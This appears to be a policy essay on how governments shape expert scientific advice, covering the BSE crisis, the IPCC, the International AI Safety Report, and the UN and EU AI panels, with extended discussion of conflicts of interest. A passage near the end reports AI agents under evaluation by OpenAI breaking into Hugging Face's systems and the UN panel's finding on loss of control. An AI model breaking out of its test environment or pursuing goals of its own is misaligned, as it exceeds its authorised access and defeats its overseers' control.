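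In its report, published in February 1989, the working party judged the risk to humans to be remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. The government repeated the reassurance for years and said much less about the warning. In May 1990 a successor committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), told policy-makers that nobody could justify saying categorically that there was no risk. On 7 June the agriculture minister assured MPs that "clear scientific evidence" showed British beef to be "perfectly safe".

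Officials also influenced what the committee wrote. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer, and the draft went to the health department and MAFF for suggested amendments. The draft said that the ban didn't cover some edible offal in which scientists had occasionally found low levels of infection, and that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. The official who later sent the paper to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone, including these two statements. SEAC was still the paper's author, and ministers could say they were following its advice.

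In September 1989 a meeting at MAFF discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps, sometimes including nerve tissue, that machines strip from a carcass. Those present recognised the possible danger but also saw that admitting it would make it hard to defend leaving other tissues out of the offal ban, and according to the minutes they agreed "not to raise it".

SEAC also relied on the government to tell it whether the existing rules were working. David Tyrrell, its chairman from 1990 to 1995, told the inquiry that the experts had received "a falsely reassuring picture", according to Farmers Weekly's *Scientists pressured to proclaim British beef safe* (1998). The committee had judged the safety of beef partly by assuming that abattoirs were removing the dangerous parts, but when inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995, they found 48% of the abattoirs breaking the offal rules.

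People who have studied the evidence disagree about MAFF's motives. Phillips concluded that the government was anxious to protect human health and that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. The inquiry's main criticism was that the wish to reassure the public had dominated policy. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find the more favourable conclusions hard to reconcile with the documents. Southwood, in *'Too secret...too late'*, also judged that MAFF had been too optimistic and too soft on industry. Motives matter for the reputations of the people involved, but less for the design of a secretariat, because an official who sincerely believes that beef is safe will remove an alarming sentence as readily as one who is protecting exports.

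After 1997 a new government accepted that MAFF's two duties conflicted. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers and has a legal power to publish its advice. When the Phillips report came out, the agency's chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that it would never keep vital information about food risks from the public, as Just Food reported. SEAC had already changed its methods by then. When asked about the risk from beef sold on the bone, it described the likely consequences of several policies and said which decisions belonged to ministers, so the scientists no longer had to guess what was politically possible.

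### Outlines and support units at the IPCC

Governments control the IPCC's questions through a formal and fairly public process. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts for a scoping meeting, and those who attend draft an outline of each report. Member governments then discuss the outline in a plenary session and must agree to it before the authors start. For the seventh assessment, experts drafted the outlines in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments agreed to them in Hangzhou, China, a few months later. The outlines fix the chapter titles, but the topics listed under each are only indicative, so authors keep some freedom to add a subject.

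Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report, so one that dislikes a topic can try to remove it years before anyone has written about it. But other governments can object, and journalists can find out who argued for what. A ministry that drafts the terms of reference for its own panel faces no such opposition. Governments that have agreed to a question also find it harder to dismiss the answer as irrelevant. However, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. In a similar process for AI, governments could approve an outline about models that nobody used by the time the report came out.

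The IPCC has a small central secretariat in Geneva, but technical support units, one for each of its three working groups, do much of the daily work. Each unit organises the authors' meetings, manages the review and helps to edit the drafts. By custom, the government of one of the working group's two co-chairs hosts the unit and pays for it. In the sixth assessment the main hosts were France, Germany and Britain, so no single government supplied the staff for the whole assessment. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so if a host government's objection led to a change, an outsider can usually find both the objection and the change.

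Publishing the comments does not protect a unit from losing its host's support. A host can disrupt the scientists' work by withdrawing that support, without trying to change anything they write. In February 2025, shortly before the Hangzhou meeting, NASA ended a contract for staff supporting Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change and had an American co-chair.

### Who staffs the AI assessments

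The International AI Safety Report has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Bengio and colleagues name 14 members of the 2026 secretariat, nine from UK AISI and five from Mila. Mila's staff make the report less dependent on the British government, and could perhaps continue some of the work if the British staff left. But Mila is the Chair's own institute, so its staff do not add another country's scrutiny the way the IPCC's plenary does. The report is also Crown property, and the 2026 edition gives a British science ministry address for enquiries.

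The division between staff and writers probably protects independence better than the division between London and Quebec. None of the named writers comes from UK AISI, and the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This makes it harder for officials to shape the report through a first draft, though they could still do so through the timetable and the handling of comments. The report names the companies and civil society groups that reviewed it, and states that the writers used their feedback "where appropriate". It doesn't print the comments or the replies, so a reader can't tell what OpenAI or a government's nominee asked for, or whether they got it. Publishing both, as the IPCC does, would be fairly easy.

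The staffing of the UN Panel was contentious from the start. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, with no say in the panel's procedures or the content of its reports. Governments feared that competition between UN agencies for money and mandates would affect the panel. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on the wider group of UN bodies that work on AI.

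They got part of what they wanted. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that three organisations would supply staff: the UN's digital office; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards; and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. But the coordinator would be Guterres's own envoy, Amandeep Gill, who heads the digital office. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe the secretariat as part of that office, which has its own policy mandate, and call for a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work.

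An office that works on global AI governance has something to gain if scientists find the existing rules inadequate. The panel's preliminary report stressed that governance frameworks are inadequate, and Tucker and colleagues criticise it for not building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act. This doesn't show that the secretariat influenced the report, because the forty experts could easily have reached this view themselves. Tucker and colleagues link the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk to the research interests of some of the panel's best-known scientists. They want the panel to explain how it chose its topics and to publish summaries of its meetings, which would help readers judge whether the secretariat or the members shaped the report's emphases. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel,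 so her criticism doesn't come from wanting it to fail.

The panel is also more exposed than the IPCC because it started with fewer rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would settle its working methods. A new member who wants to know whether the panel may take up a question will probably ask the staff. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, some UN bodies have given governments "advice based on self-serving interpretations of rules and procedure". This is the view of one former negotiator from one side of the talks. The panel could reduce the danger by writing its own rules.

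The panel has useful freedom in choosing its subjects. Besides its annual report, it can publish short thematic briefs when something important happens in AI. The briefs get a lighter scientific review, so they are better suited to warnings than to final judgements.

### What UK AISI stopped asking

UK AISI and its American counterpart at NIST do their own testing and have no separate secretariat. A government can steer them through their remit. Ten days after UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, the British science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), set out its new remit in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

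The letter said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its 2023 launch paper had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms it would study. The institute would now concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. The letter also kept a more speculative subject, the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves, and cited the International AI Safety Report in support.

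Kyle gave sensible reasons. AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and an institute with limited staff can't test everything. The public could also see what had changed and who was responsible, which was not the case for MAFF's scientists in 1987. Ministers are entitled to set priorities for a taxpayer-funded body. The letter did not say whether the institute's own scientists had recommended dropping bias, or what evidence would lead the institute to take it up again.

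It did say that Kyle's department would deal with bias through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. But funding remedies is a different job from testing models and reporting the findings, as an institute does. The department ceased to exist in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report had dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition, which Bengio and colleagues presented as complementing broader work such as the UN Panel's. When the UN Panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues complained that it covered the inequalities and widely spread harms of existing AI systems in much less depth than frontier risks. Each body had a reason to concentrate on something else, and all of them gave bias less attention.

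The American centre's brief to focus on "demonstrable risks" could have a similar effect. It discourages speculation, but researchers usually have to investigate a new danger before they can demonstrate it.

### Raising a question nobody asked

The EU's scientific panel has a legal way around this problem. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. It must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, which would bring extra duties for its developer. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

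The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model, but it doesn't have to. A written alert still makes inaction harder to excuse, because officials can no longer say that nobody told them. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work, but the Commission decides whether to make the request.

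Most of the panel's work will begin more routinely. The AI Office provides its secretariat and tells it where scientific help would be useful. According to the European Commission, officials at the meeting on 23 November 2026 presented the AI Office's priorities and invited members to suggest topics of their own "for discussion with the AI Office". The members also discussed the scope of their first projects, which include harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks" as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a wider range than UK AISI's remit. An alert would matter most if the panel and the AI Office disagreed about whether a subject deserved attention.

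The power has two large gaps. It covers particular models, so it is much better suited to a system that helps people make pathogens than to a gradual loss of jobs caused by hundreds of products. The panel also can't use it until it learns of the danger. Outside scientists with a similar power in 1987 could not have used it to warn MAFF about BSE, because MAFF was keeping the disease secret from most of them.

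### The case for officials' help

An assessment without officials might avoid many of these problems and still be useless. The UN Panel's 40 members, who come from every region, published a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment. That would have been very hard if they had also had to book their own meetings and chase reviewers. Guterres wanted the report in time for a meeting of governments in July, and a better one in October would have come too late. Officials also know which laws are under review and which words have a legal meaning. An expert who misuses "systemic risk" in a report on the AI Act can confuse the people who enforce it.

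The Southwood Working Party shows the value and the danger of this help. The scientists were close enough to MAFF to learn what was happening in slaughterhouses and insist on a change the same day, but also to know what would annoy the ministry. It was reasonable for an official to tell them that a ban on cattle brains would be hard to enforce, since this was a fact about abattoirs that they could check. A warning that ministers would not pay for it is different, because the scientists could have recommended the ban anyway and left ministers to explain in public why it cost too much.

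A few working rules would preserve most of the benefit. Secretariat staff can take instructions from the chair while they work on the assessment, and the experts can write the first draft and approve the minutes. The chair can ask outsiders for papers that the department did not supply. Publishing the comments and replies takes staff time, which is scarce when a report is due every year. Detailed minutes may make some members more guarded, though summaries that don't name speakers would reduce this problem. Officials who want to talk to the experts about money or politics can do it in writing, so that there is a record. Ten years after Southwood's conversation with Andrews, the two men disagreed about what Andrews had said, and the inquiry had no note of it to consult.

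## Choosing the experts and handling their outside interests

A government that wants a particular answer can often get it by choosing experts who already believe it. It then doesn't need to pressure them, and they can truthfully call the findings their own. Selection is difficult even for a government with no preferred answer, because many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that make it or receive money from them.

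### Who picks whom

Choosing a panel involves nomination, shortlisting, appointment and balancing. Nomination determines whose names come up. Shortlisting cuts the list of nominees to a length that a minister or committee can consider, and appointment is the formal decision. Balancing, which usually happens during shortlisting, means adjusting the group as a whole so that its members don't all come from the same field or region.

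The person with the formal power to appoint may have little real choice. Suppose a ministry wants 12 experts on AI and biological weapons and receives 300 names. A shortlist of 40 would leave the minister a choice. But if officials send exactly 12 names, the minister can only accept the list or dispute it, so the officials have in effect picked the panel. The need for a balanced panel gives officials more discretion, because they can drop an outspoken virologist and explain, perhaps truthfully, that the panel already had two virologists.

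Five procedures divide the steps as follows:

| Body | Who nominates | Who shortlists | Who appoints | How the group is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations | The Bureau, which governments elect | The Bureau | Subject, region, gender, institution and discipline |
| US National Academies | Academy members, the sponsor, outside groups and the public | Academy staff | The president of the National Academy of Sciences | Expertise and points of view, with public comment on the provisional list |
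| International AI Safety Report | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each name an adviser | No separate step | Britain chose the Chair, who chose the writers | One adviser for each country or organisation |
| UN Panel | Candidates apply, and governments can put names forward | The Secretary-General, after a review by three UN bodies | The General Assembly | Discipline, region, gender and level of development, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation |
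| EU panel | Candidates apply | The European Commission | The European Commission | Expertise, geography and gender, with no ties to AI providers |

At the IPCC, governments nominate candidate authors and elect the Bureau, the group of scientists that oversees the work, but they cannot appoint authors. The Bureau selects authors from the nominees based on their CVs and publications (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Organisations can also nominate candidates. In 2025, the American Geophysical Union and a group of universities formed an alliance to nominate American scientists because the US government had stopped taking part in the IPCC's work.

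The US National Academies are a private body that carries out studies for the federal government, which usually pays for them. The sponsoring agency can suggest names for a study's committee but doesn't appoint anyone. Under a 1997 law, the Academies must publish the provisional members' names and biographies and invite comments, normally for 20 days, so critics can object to a member before the committee has written anything.

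Britain's procedure for the International AI Safety Report is much faster, but it depends heavily on the choice of Chair, and no outside body reviewed the selection of Bengio. Governments control only the advisory panel, and many of them nominated officials. In July 2025, according to the British government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, the American member was a lawyer at the Commerce Department and the British member was the science ministry's chief scientific adviser. Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer. Such people would be a strange choice to write an independent report, but as advisers they can tell the Chair what governments and companies will find unclear or unconvincing.

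The European Commission (2025) invited scientists to apply for the EU panel and selected the members itself. The panel advises the Commission's own AI Office, so the body commissioning the advice controls every step after the application. The implementing regulation restricts its choice by specifying that the experts should be independent of any AI provider (European Union, 2025). This protects the panel from companies but doesn't stop the Commission from choosing scientists who are likely to agree with it.

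### How the UN chose its forty

Governments spent much of 2025 arguing over who should choose the members of the UN Panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a draft from 15 May that gave the job to an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, ten nominated and elected by governments and ten appointed by the Secretary-General. By 24 June, a new draft circulated by the United Nations (2025) had replaced the committee with an open call, a list of 40 candidates from the Secretary-General and appointment by the General Assembly. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, the former negotiator Tony Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

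The UN General Assembly's August resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps the June procedure. It requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but reserves no seats for them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, by 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 succeeded. The post is unpaid and lasts three years. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that most members had been attending two or three meetings a week. Few people can do that unless an employer keeps paying them, which favours candidates from wealthy universities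 and large companies.

The selection was effectively made before the list reached the Assembly. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates. The same three organisations now supply the panel's secretariat. There is no evidence that they favoured people who would be easy to work with, but the question would not have arisen with the appointment committee in the May draft.

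The panel was balanced on the measures the UN had chosen. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that it has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, and that only China, Germany and the United States reached the limit of two per nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to who employs someone. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists an Ethiopian at Microsoft, a French scientist at Google DeepMind, a German at Meta and an Italian at Salesforce. All four work for American technology companies or their subsidiaries, but none counts as American. The limit on affiliations didn't prevent this because it applies to each company separately. In principle, the Secretary-General could have filled all 40 seats with two employees from each of 20 technology companies.

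The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. Paraguay joined the United States in opposition, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) called the majority overwhelming, although 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position. The American delegate objected to the panel's existence rather than to particular scientists, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), also includes a complaint from Ukraine about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's delegate said that his close links to Russian institutions and his role in managing a large state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's list gives his post as managing director of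 human-centric AI at Sberbank.

The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine couldn't vote against Neznamov alone and abstained on the whole list, while supporting the panel itself. A single vote protects scientists from hostile governments, which might otherwise have tried to remove an Israeli or Iranian member. But it also means nobody examines a serious objection to one person. The Academies' comment period would suit the UN better, because governments and the public could raise objections while the Secretary-General still had time to investigate them.

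### One scientist leading two assessments

On 3 March 2026 the new members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio already chaired the International AI Safety Report, so he now helps lead both of the main international assessments of AI. He has the final say over the Safety Report's content, but at the UN he is only one of 40 members.

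The overlap extends beyond Bengio. The Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran sits on both the UN Panel and the Safety Report's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the same advisory panel. Mila, Bengio's institute, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, says that several members of its community also contributed to the UN's preliminary report. Bengio had earlier sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, as the British government noted in *International AI Safety Report*.

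Sharing a chair has practical advantages. The UN Panel can much more easily avoid duplicating the Safety Report, which the British delegate asked about at the June briefing. Few other people have read as much of the evidence as the chair or have as much experience getting dozens of scientists to agree on a text. The UN Panel had very little time to write its first report, so it needed someone who had done this before.

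The disadvantage is that agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks. A minister who doubts that AI agents could escape human control might find the same warning in both. If two groups had reached it independently, the second report should make the minister considerably more confident in the warning. It should add less if the same person helped to frame both reports, because the same mistaken assumption could easily appear in each. Both could also omit the same things, which a reader is even less likely to notice.

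Some critics think this has already happened. One contributor to Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the UN report's definition of AI, and argues that the definition focuses on what the system can do and neglects the people who decide how to build it. This is a judgement about emphasis, and other members may have wanted the same wording. Ressa works on disinformation and press freedom, which gives the panel's leadership a different perspective.

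Bengio also co-leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own. In September 2026 the UN Panel judged that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt such goals. Governments that accept this have more reason to support LawZero's research. Bengio was warning about the danger well before he founded LawZero, so his beliefs probably led him to start the organisation, rather than the organisation shaping his beliefs. Even so, a company scientist whose employer stood to benefit from a finding would have to declare that interest, and readers should have the same information about a non-profit.

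The simplest remedy would be to appoint a different chair for one of the assessments when the current term ends. Until then, the UN Panel could ask outside scientists who disagree with Bengio to review the sections on loss of control, and publish their reviews.

### Three ways to disclose an interest

Rules on outside interests cover ties such as shares in a company that sells AI safety tests, but not experts' prior opinions, which a panel has to balance. The IPCC and the National Academies both make this distinction, because anyone who has thought about the subject will have opinions on it.

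International scientific committees differ mainly in who sees their experts' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues compare three approaches. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential forms.

Besides publishing each expert's interests, the medicines agency grades them and restricts what the expert may do, so that someone who has worked on one drug cannot help to judge a rival. Companies can enforce these rules in court. In 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence because an expert the agency had consulted was involved with a rival product. Such rules make officials take recusal seriously, but they can also delay a decision even when the expert's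 advice was sound.

WHO asks experts to declare their outside interests on a form before a meeting, and its staff decide whether they can take part. During the 2009 flu pandemic, WHO was criticized for keeping the names of its emergency committee secret, which it did to protect the members from pressure. In 2010 the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that three scientists who had helped to prepare WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu had received money from makers of flu drugs or vaccines. WHO had not disclosed these ties. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but by then many people had heard the accusation. WHO might have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the ties in 2004.

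The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011. In 2010, it admitted that a 2007 report was wrong to suggest that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and critics questioned the business connections of its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri. Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, for an independent review. The council recommended a rigorous conflict policy for everyone with responsibility for a report, from the leadership to the review editors. It also recommended formal criteria for choosing authors, because scientists in some countries didn't understand how the IPCC decided whether to select them.

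An episode in 2011 showed why the policy was needed. The IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from a scenario co-written by Sven Teske, a Greenpeace employee who was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. Someone else should have judged the scenario's merits, even though it had appeared in a scientific journal and Teske was well qualified to discuss it. An AI researcher who helps assess their own forecast or benchmark is in much the same position.

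Confidential review may make people more willing to mention a spouse's shares or a job offer, because only a few colleagues will read about it. But outsiders have to trust the reviewers, and may have a different standard for what counts as a conflict. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the 20 members of a National Academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that its report didn't disclose. The Academies replied that every member had complied with the Academies' policy and that it was unfair to substitute another definition of a conflict. Published declarations would have let readers apply their own definition.

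### Evidence from drug advisers' votes

The best evidence that outside interests affect expert judgements comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its committees of outside experts vote in public on questions such as whether a drug's benefits exceed its risks. The FDA also discloses many of the members' financial ties, so researchers can compare those ties with the members' votes.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in the Milbank Quarterly covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the company whose drug was under discussion from members who also had ties to its competitors, and compared both groups with members who had no ties.

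Members with ties only to the drug's maker had odds of voting in its favour that were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of supporting the drug, a member with ties only to its maker would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker and for none of its competitors had odds almost five times those of members with no ties, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias (their odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

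The study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may invite doctors onto their advisory boards because those doctors already like their drugs. Either way, a doctor with such ties is likely to favour the company if chosen for a committee. Selling the shares or leaving the board should help if the tie causes the bias, but a member who was already biased will stay biased.

Advisers with conflicts of interest can skew a committee's vote without changing the result. In a 2006 JAMA paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that 28% of advisers disclosed a conflict but only 1% of members withdrew. Excluding the votes of those with conflicts would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. In February 2005, however, an FDA committee narrowly supported keeping the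 painkiller Bextra on the market and allowing Vioxx to return, and it would have opposed both without the votes of advisers who had ties to the drugs' makers. The New York Times found that ten of the 32 advisers had worked as consultants for those companies, and that they had voted nine to one in favour on both questions.

These results apply to AI only with some adjustment. An FDA committee usually votes on one company's product, so a member's ties to several competing companies partly offset each other. But many questions about AI affect the whole industry. If a panel concludes that nobody can test advanced models reliably, every developer may face stricter rules, and a member who consults for five of them has more reason to resist that conclusion than a member who consults for one. Ties to competing companies should therefore be less of a concern when a panel assesses one model than when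 it assesses AI in general.

Another difference is that most AI panels write by consensus. FDA votes leave a record that researchers can analyse, but a member of a consensus panel can soften a sentence in a meeting without leaving a trace. Ressa told the Assembly that consensus among 40 people meant building "toward the center", so the report expressed the minimum level of the members' concern. A member with a conflict of interest could weaken the report slightly without having to win a vote.

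### The UN Panel's missing declarations

The UN strengthened its disclosure rule during the negotiations but also made it less precise. An early June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but it specified "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The final resolution requires candidates, and members throughout their term, to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, but it no longer mentions perceived conflicts. It doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, or say who should review them or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The UN Panel has to write such rules itself, whereas a plenary of governments settles them at the IPCC.

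The preliminary report, published in July 2026, contained no declarations of individual members' interests, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out. The biographies on the UN's website show the obvious ties, such as the four jobs at American technology companies, the Spanish member's role as co-founder of the AI company Multiverse Computing, and one Chinese member's founding of Alibaba Cloud. But these short biographies don't cover shares, consulting fees or research grants. A professor who kept a large amount of stock after leaving an AI company could have more money at stake than many of its current employees.

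Governments had raised the issue in June. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had affiliations with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa answered that the panel had continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents, and that members raised any concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. These precautions are useful, but mostly against outside interference. She didn't mention recusal or publication, so her answer left open what happens when a member has a conflict of interest.

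In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and concluded that stopping it gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents. Several panel members worked for companies with an interest in OpenAI or Hugging Face. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Salesforce and Google had invested in Hugging Face in 2023, and Google and Meta compete with OpenAI.

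These interests point in different directions, and the brief was critical of OpenAI, citing neglected cybersecurity practices and deeper problems with training. There is no sign that a competitor's employee pressed for a harsher finding or that Microsoft's employee argued for a milder one, but a reader might still wonder. The panel could have addressed this in advance by publishing each member's relevant interests with the brief and saying who helped draft it.

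Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, which it did after the newspaper's investigation. A rule about employers would miss links through donors, which are more distant than employment.

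One such connection had been public since 2025. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, started with about $30 million from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. An investor in Anthropic might benefit when a UN body criticises OpenAI, but it would take many more assumptions to conclude that this would distort a finding. Bengio surely cares more about his scientific reputation than about a donor's investments. But the UN left a newspaper to draw attention to such links, which made them look more sinister than they probably were.

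The panel's own funding raises separate questions, which depend on the donors' conditions. For the members, Tucker and colleagues recommend published declarations of interests, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on recusal. The panel could adopt all three without a new resolution. Some members might object that they applied on the understanding that their forms would be confidential. To address this, the panel could publish the type of each interest but omit exact sums and family members' names.

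### When the experts work in industry

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude competent people. Companies train almost all of the most capable AI models, and some knowledge about how those models fail exists only inside the companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Many who stay in universities depend on company grants or computing power. Bommasani argues that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should lead the search for scientific consensus, but acknowledges that it relies heavily on industry funding. A panel that excluded everyone with an industry tie might consist largely of people who had never trained a large model.

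The FDA had a similar problem. A study it commissioned in 2007 found that advisers with waivers for conflicts of interest tended to be somewhat more expert than the others. Companies want to consult the best specialists, so barring their consultants will exclude some of those specialists.

One compromise is to admit industry experts in limited numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and creating a separate advisory council of large and small companies. The cap limits the industry's total influence, unlike the UN's rule of two per affiliation. But three people who know the unpublished details can easily dominate a small group, since nobody else can contradict them.

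A better solution is to separate giving evidence from judging it. An engineer from OpenAI can explain to a panel how its agents got out of their test environment, answer questions and correct mistakes in a draft, all without helping to decide how serious the incident was. This is less convenient for the panel, which has to know what to ask. It also needs a few members who can tell when an answer is incomplete, such as former company researchers who have sold their shares or staff from public testing institutes.

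The EU panel will test a stricter approach, because the AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI providers and to make their declarations of interest public. The Commission filled the panel, so enough qualified candidates exist for at least one such body. Finding enough for several at once may be harder, and independent academics may know less about the newest models than the people who built them. The Commission can partly make up for that lack of knowledge by using its legal powers to obtain information from developers.

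Recusal from particular questions can handle many of the remaining cases. A scientist at Google DeepMind could help the UN Panel assess AI in medical imaging but stay out of a brief on an accident at OpenAI. Recusal works less well for questions about the whole industry, such as whether voluntary safety commitments are effective, because a company employee would have to withdraw from much of the report. That employee would be more useful as a witness or reviewer than as a member.

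The rules should also cover ties to governments. The UN Panel's Japanese member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and its Singaporean member leads development of a language model at AI Singapore, a national programme. Both have relevant experience, and neither post is improper. But either member might find it awkward to criticise a policy or product that their own government supports, just as a Microsoft employee might find it awkward to criticise Microsoft.

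A government can also use a conflict rule to choose the experts it wants. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants compromised their independence. The order didn't bar scientists who worked for companies the agency regulated. University researchers had to give up either their grants or their seats. A federal court struck down the policy in 2020. An AI ministry could do the same by treating a grant from a safety charity as a disqualifying conflict and a salary from an AI company as useful experience. This would be harder if the rule treated both ties alike and someone outside the ministry decided who had to withdraw.

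## Protecting experts from dismissal

Even carefully chosen experts may tell a government something it doesn't want to hear. The government can then dismiss them, and they know this before they start writing.

If a minister removes one member of a ten-person AI panel a week after she calls a popular model unsafe, the other nine learn which subject got her removed. Next year's report may then be milder without any order from the minister, because two of them no longer think stronger wording is worth arguing for. Scientists elsewhere also hear about the removal, and the most outspoken may decline to join. The threat of dismissal is stronger for people who have more to lose. An unpaid professor loses little and may even gain a reputation for courage, whereas the head of a government testing institute loses a salary and access to unreleased models that few other employers can offer.

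Dismissal is the most visible way to sideline experts, because it ends an appointment early and makes people ask why. A government needs no reason to let a term expire, and outsiders can rarely tell this from ordinary turnover. It can also dissolve the whole panel, sometimes just by not renewing its charter. Most American advisory committees need a new charter every two years, and in August 2017 the first Trump administration let the charter lapse for a 15-member committee that advised on the National Climate Assessment. A government can also leave the existing experts in place and set up a rival group that is more likely to agree with it.

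### Robert Watson and David Nutt

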